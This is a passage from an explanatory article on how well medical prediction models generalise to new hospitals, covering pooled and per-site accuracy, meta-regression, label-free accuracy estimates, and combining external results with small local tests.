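| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The pooled AUROC ranks the five models in the reverse order of their results in Indiana, so anyone choosing by the pooled figure would have picked the worst model for a new hospital. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the order of models with similar scores there could easily be due to chance. The drop from the pooled figure to the Indiana figure was statistically significant for the four models trained on data with unequal pneumonia rates, and almost absent for the fifth, where the rates were equal.

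Calibration results for each site would also have revealed a problem. The calibration slope, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 across the combinations of training and test hospitals.

The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 33% from the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a neural network distinguished their images every time. A score for "Mount Sinai" is therefore also a pooled average over departments, and it may partly reflect the model recognising the scanner.

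### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, and photographs of the eye can reveal it early. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

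Google then studied the system in use at 11 Thai clinics, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The problems included poor lighting, images the system could not grade, slow internet connections and long journeys for patients the system referred elsewhere, as NZ Optics reported in *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

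Accuracy on gradable images contains none of this, whichever way one summarises it over sites. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% at every clinic, so τ is zero. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and 200 have photos that the system cannot grade, whether or not they are ill. If the clinic refers everyone with an ungradable photo:

- Among the 800 patients with gradable photos, the system refers 76 who have the disease and 36 who do not.
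- The clinic refers the other 200, of whom 20 have the disease.
- In total, 312 patients travel to a specialist and 96 of them have the disease.

From the published accuracy, one would expect 14% of patients to need a referral and two-thirds of those referred to be ill. In this clinic, 31% need one, and fewer than a third of them are ill. A clinic with better lighting could have the same accuracy and half as many referrals. The share of patients for whom the system gives a usable answer also varies between sites, so summaries should report its average and spread separately.

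A later study in Thai clinics, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that the system was 94.7% accurate at these new sites, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked the images. Clinics still referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images.

The second Epic sepsis model has a similar gap. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. That removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases at each site. If the model gives no usable warning for the excluded patients, it catches 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

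### What a buyer can find out

Hospitals often lack the figures needed to calculate any of these summaries. Only institutions with access to Epic's customer website can read its documentation. Epic told Jercich that its customers have "complete transparency". In the material that Patel and colleagues obtained, the company gave an AUROC for each site for the deterioration and end-of-life indexes, an interval for the sepsis model, and a single average for a model that predicts missed appointments.

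The US Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of the medical devices it authorizes, but these can also lack detail. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, examined the summaries for 130 AI devices authorized between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 93 did not report an evaluation at more than one site. Only 41 gave the number of sites, which was one or two for 12 of the devices.

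### Which failures come to light?

These cases are a selected sample, because researchers chose models that were widely used or already under suspicion. A list of known failures can make a warning sign look better than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 models fail at new hospitals, and that results at the tested sites vary widely for 16 of the 20 failures and 48 of the 80 successes. Someone who studied only the failures would find wide variation in 80% of them and might think it a strong warning. But only 16 of the 64 models with wide variation fail, and that 25% failure rate is barely higher than the 20% rate for all models.

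Some successful models also vary widely in performance. The deterioration index had AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.85 in independent tests, yet its average matched Epic's figure. Zech and colleagues mention an eye disease system whose AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems, and even the lowest value would satisfy most users.

Selection can also work in the other direction and hide failures. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, and their own review left out studies that did not report an AUROC. Hospitals that stop using a model may never publish its results.

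The number of failures also depends on the definition of failure. With a minimum AUROC of 0.70, the first sepsis model fails at six of Lyons and colleagues' nine hospitals, but with a minimum of 0.60 it fails at two. The pneumonia model would meet both minimums in Indiana, although its AUROC there was 0.12 below the pooled figure. The Thai eye screening system would meet almost any minimum for accuracy, so its problems would count as a failure only if the clinics had also set a limit on ungradable images or referrals.

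## Can a new site's own data predict better than any summary?

An average, a worst-domain score or a prediction interval gives every new hospital the same forecast, whether it is a cancer centre or a rural clinic. But a hospital has information about itself, such as which scanners it uses and its sepsis rate. It can also run the model on its own records and, with some work, check a sample of the predictions against what happened to the patients.

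### Adjusting for known features of the site

Meta-regression extends the two-level model by letting expected performance depend on a feature xₖ of the site:

θₖ = β₀ + β₁xₖ + uₖ, where uₖ has mean 0 and a smaller variance than τ² if the feature explains some of the differences

In a straight-line fit to the results from Lyons and colleagues' nine hospitals, the first Epic sepsis model's AUROC falls by 0.019 for each extra percentage point of patients with sepsis. The standard deviation around the line is 0.044, compared with 0.07 around the plain average. When the sepsis rate is known, the intervals below use six degrees of freedom instead of seven because the slope must also be estimated.

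| Sepsis rate at the new hospital | Expected AUROC | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 12% | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.70 |
| 18% | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.63 |

Knowing that the rate is 5% makes the interval about a third narrower. The last row is an extrapolation, since no hospital in the study had a rate above 12.1%. The Colorado result of 0.73 lies above the whole interval. A feature that hospitals measure differently, like the sepsis rate, is a poor basis for a forecast.

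Data from only a few sites can support only one or two features. The protocol *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* allows meta-regression only with ten or more studies, and only as an exploratory analysis. It lists seven features to examine, including the study design, the definition of the outcome, and the mean and spread of the linear predictor. In a 2018 conference abstract on how study characteristics affect prognostic models, Damen, Debray and colleagues also required at least ten validations of the same model.

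Suppose seven features have nothing to do with a model's performance. With five sites, the chance that at least one of them correlates with performance beyond 0.8 in either direction is about 54%. With ten sites it is 4%. Putting all seven into one regression would be no safer, because with ten sites they would explain 78% of the variance on average by chance alone. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a meta-analysis of heart disease models, tested one feature at a time, which avoids the regression problem but still leaves the risk that an unrelated feature correlates strongly by chance.

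Some features are easy for a new hospital to obtain. It can find the mean and spread of the linear predictor by running the model on its own records, without knowing which patients turned out to have the disease.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Machine learning researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled cases, those for which nobody has recorded the right answer. The simplest method averages the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, across cases. If a model is 95% confident about 100 patients and 65% confident about another 100, and these probabilities are correct, it should be right for 80% of all 200.

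Neural networks are usually overconfident, so their average confidence tends to overestimate their accuracy, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Researchers therefore use labelled data from the original sites to correct the estimate. For example, a model might have an average confidence of 96% at those sites but an accuracy of 90%.

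- The difference-of-confidences method looks at how far average confidence drops. If it is 91% at the new hospital, the simplest version predicts an accuracy of 85%.
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the threshold that 90% of the original cases exceed, to match the accuracy there. If 80% of the new hospital's cases exceed the same threshold, it predicts an accuracy of 80%.

Other methods compare the answers of several models. If two models are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. If they agree on only 68% at a new hospital, the accuracy of each may have fallen to 80%. Real models share some errors, so researchers use a pattern related to accuracy-on-the-line. When accuracy on new data follows a line across many models, agreement between pairs of models often follows a line with nearly the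 same slope. A hospital can measure agreement without labels, so it can estimate the slope without testing models on labeled cases.

This method can still fail when models share errors. If two models both rely on the colour of a tissue stain, and the colour means something else at a new hospital, they will agree and both be wrong.

Rare diseases also make accuracy harder to predict. Suppose that at the original sites a model calls 90% of patients healthy and is right about 95% of them, but is right about only 60% of those it calls ill. Its accuracy is 91.5%, and a correction that gives every answer the same confidence would predict that figure everywhere. At a hospital where the model calls half the patients ill, accuracy would be 77.5% if the 95% and 60% rates held. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues correct the confidence separately for each class, which also lets them estimate sensitivity, precision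 and AUROC. In 6,572 test settings covering six tasks, their tool had 43% less estimation error than earlier methods for real-world classification, and less than half as much for outlining objects in images. They designed it mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner.

No method of this kind can detect a change in what the labels mean. If two hospitals have identical images but one counts smaller tumours as positive, the model is equally confident at both, but its accuracy differs. In Koyun's pathology tests, adjusting probabilities at the training site made calibration worse in 16% of cases between the five Camelyon17 hospitals, and in 61% of cases on pairs of datasets with different label definitions. On those pairs, the classifiers' mean AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance.

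### How well the label-free estimates work

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 test datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
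|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: photos with artificial blur, noise and so on | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| FMoW: satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| RxRx1: cells from new laboratory batches | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6 |
| iWildCam: new wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17: tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert: worst subgroup of chest X-ray patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

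Most methods work on the artificial distortions that earlier studies usually tested, but most fail on the two medical datasets. On Camelyon17, the agreement score correlates negatively with accuracy, so someone choosing a model by that score would tend to pick a less accurate one. Only one method, which measures how far apart a network places the classes it predicts, worked on both medical datasets, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.78. With ten methods tested, those two results may be luck, and the same method reached only 0.27 on the wildlife cameras.

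Yu and colleagues suggest that misleading clues cause many of the failures. In a set of celebrity photos, models had learned to link blond hair with women, so they confidently classified blond men as not blond. When the researchers built subgroups from single object categories, without such a clue, five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A hospital rarely knows beforehand whether its model relies on a misleading clue.

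These tests also measure only the ranking of models. Every estimate could be 10 points too high and the rank correlation would still be perfect. A hospital with one model needs to know how well it performs. Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, a collection of 180 sets of images of the same ten kinds of object, including photos in unusual colours, cartoons and computer-generated pictures. For one standard network, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 6.65 points across methods, compared with 3.62 points on artificially distorted photos. The average error on cartoons found by web search was 9.14 points. The best method overall, which used agreement between models, had an error of 4.56 points.

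A simple baseline ignores the new site's data and predicts the average across sites. If performance is normally distributed across sites, this baseline has a mean absolute error of about 0.8τ, or 4 points when τ is 5 points. An estimator with an error of 6.65 points would be more accurate only if τ were above about 8 points. The 180 image sets are probably more varied than a typical group of hospitals, so the estimator's error could be smaller for hospitals.

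Sun and colleagues also had many more labelled sets than hospitals do. To predict accuracy on one set, they fitted a regression to the other 179. This is a meta-regression in which the site feature is a statistic from unlabelled data, and it has the same limit on the number of sites. With five labelled hospitals, the fitted line would be very uncertain.

### Adding a small labelled sample

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by finding the correct answers for some of its own patients. A small test on those patients is imprecise by itself, but the hospital can combine the results with those from earlier sites.

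Suppose the earlier sites have a mean AUROC of 0.80 and a τ of 0.05. A new hospital tests the model and gets 0.70, with a standard error of 0.04. If true performance and chance errors are normally distributed, the best combined estimate weights each source by 1 divided by its variance.

1. The precision of the earlier sites as a forecast is 1/0.05², or 400. The precision of the local test is 1/0.04², or 625.
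2. The combined estimate is (400 × 0.80 + 625 × 0.70) / 1,025, or about 0.74.
3. Its standard deviation is 1/√1,025, or 0.031.

The local test raises the chance that the true AUROC is below 0.70 from 2% to about 11%. A hospital that ignored the earlier sites would put the chance at 50%, because its own estimate is exactly 0.70.

To get a local standard error of 0.04, the hospital needs about 170 patients if half of them have the disease, or about 570 if a tenth do. The earlier sites contribute as much precision as a local test with a standard error of 0.05, which would take about 110 patients if half of them had the disease.

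The calculation depends heavily on τ, as the table shows for the same average and the same local result.

| τ | Weight on the local test | Combined estimate | Chance below 0.70 before the test | Chance below 0.70 after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.78 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 0.74 | 2% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 86% | 0.71 | 16% | 36% |

A published average of 0.80 is compatible with all three rows, so a hospital can't use the average alone to decide how much weight to give its own result. A worst-domain score isn't enough either. The hospital could roughly estimate τ from a full list of site scores, or from a prediction interval and the number of sites.

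The estimate of τ can also be wrong. If the earlier sites were small, the estimate of τ² is often zero, and the formula then gives the local test no weight. The mean of the earlier sites is also uncertain, so a more careful formula adds the square of its standard error to τ². Where a meta-regression is reliable, the hospital can replace the mean with the expected value for sites like itself, and τ² with the smaller remaining variance.

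The hospital should also check whether the two sources are compatible. Under the model, local results should vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.04²), or 0.064. A result of 0.70 is 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, which is not unusual. A result of 0.60 would be 3.1 standard deviations below. In that case, before averaging the two sources, the hospital should check whether it belongs in the same pool as the earlier sites and whether it defined the disease differently.

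### Three regimes in intensive care

Local data can also improve the model itself. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) studied how much local data this takes, using records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. The models predicted circulatory failure, acute kidney injury, and blood levels of lactate and creatinine.

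For linear models, their method of refitting uses the same logic as the combined AUROC. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − Xᵢβ)² + α‖β − β_source‖²

where the sum covers local patients and β_source holds the coefficients from the other databases. A large α keeps the model close to the external one, and a small α lets the local patients decide. The researchers choose α by cross-validation on the local data. For models made of decision trees, they keep the questions each tree asks and update only the predictions at the ends of its branches.

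By repeating this with random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more local patients, they found three regimes:

- With very few local patients, the external model works best unchanged.
- With more, refitting the external model works best.
- With a very large number, a model trained only on local patients is at least as good, and the external data add nothing.

For five of the six general adult databases, a model trained only on local data needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match one trained on external data. The external data stopped improving predictions once there were about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. At a Chinese children's hospital, only about 100 local patients were needed to match the external model for predicting lactate or creatinine. One of the databases combines 207 US hospitals, so its overall figures may not apply to a single hospital in it.

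Counting patients this way helps separate a badly transferred model from a difficult site. Londschien and colleagues found that the databases with the largest errors were not necessarily those where the external model transferred worst, because some prediction tasks are harder everywhere. Their training method aims to limit the worst-case error by penalising models whose average error differs between databases. They considered choosing the strength of the penalty by the worst database's error, but differences in difficulty also made that comparison unreliable, so they used the average.

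### Borrowing from similar sites

In *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026) train some models on each site separately and others on all sites together, then use the new site's patients to set each model's weight. A site that resembles the new one can therefore count for more than the rest.

They first simulated four source sites with 1,500 people each. Two of the four resembled the new site. The baseline was an ordinary combination of models trained on the pooled data.

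- Without local patients, the multisite method was no better, and it was worse when sites differed a lot. At the largest difference, its error was 0.103, compared with 0.080 for the pooled method.
- With 25 to 150 local patients, its error was never above 0.035, while the pooled method's reached 0.082.
- With 25 local patients and moderate differences, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for a model trained on those 25 patients alone. With 150 patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008.

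The simulation favours the method because every new site had two close matches. The researchers then predicted which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia at ten US research centres. As local data increased, the multisite method did better at six centres, about the same at three, and worse at one. At one of the six, the multisite method's prediction error fell from 0.147 without local patients to 0.124 with up to 100, compared with about 0.141 for the pooled method. That centre had only 124 participants, so each test set had about 37 people, about nine of whom developed dementia.

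Bayly and colleagues report that the method performed better at centres with a close match among the others, but its gains over the pooled method do not follow that pattern well. Of the centres they cite, the one with the closest match showed no clear gain, while the most isolated one did gain. They also note that even 25 to 100 local patients can be hard to obtain when the outcome takes years to appear, and that an unrepresentative sample can make the predictions worse.

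A hospital that refits a model also needs other patients to test it on. Results on the patients used for refitting would overstate the model's performance, just as training accuracy does.

### Should local tests replace external ones?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that testing a model at one or a few outside hospitals can't show that it is safe everywhere. Researchers often choose those hospitals because their data are available, while companies sell the model to many others. Some models also use information about how a hospital works, such as the tests its staff order. Youssef and colleagues write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

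They propose that every hospital test a model before using it, and repeat the test regularly:

1. Run the model on the hospital's past records.
2. Run it in silent mode, recording its predictions for current patients without acting on them, and compare these with what happens.
3. Adjust the model using the data from the silent period.
4. Keep testing after the model goes into use, because patients and practices change.

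Silent mode also prevents the predictions from affecting the outcomes used to evaluate them. Once doctors see the predictions, they may respond to a correct warning with treatment that prevents the outcome, and the warning will then look like a false alarm.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one good result is never enough, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, agreed in 2024 that hospitals need to validate AI where they use it. But he said he knew of no US health system capable of doing so, Axios reported in *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

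Small hospitals have the most difficulty testing models. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review, found that they often lack the staff, equipment, money and patient numbers to do so. People interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* wanted local tests but doubted that every hospital or clinic could sustain them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reported that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models in 2023 checked accuracy on their own data and 44% checked for bias, with lower rates at rural hospitals and those in poor areas. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals using outside developers' models.

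A small hospital may have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely, however much it spends. Suppose a rural hospital uses a model on 200 patients a year, of whom 20 have the disease. If the AUROC is about 0.70, one year of data gives a standard error of 0.068, and the hospital would need about three years of data to reach 0.04. By then the model or the patients may have changed. If τ across earlier sites is 0.05, combining their results with one year of local data gives a standard deviation of 0.040, about as precise as three years of local data alone.

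External results are therefore most valuable to the hospitals least able to test a model themselves, which is a reason to keep external validation alongside local tests. They also help a hospital decide which models are worth testing. If hospitals published their local results with standard errors, the next hospital would have data from more sites and a better estimate of τ.
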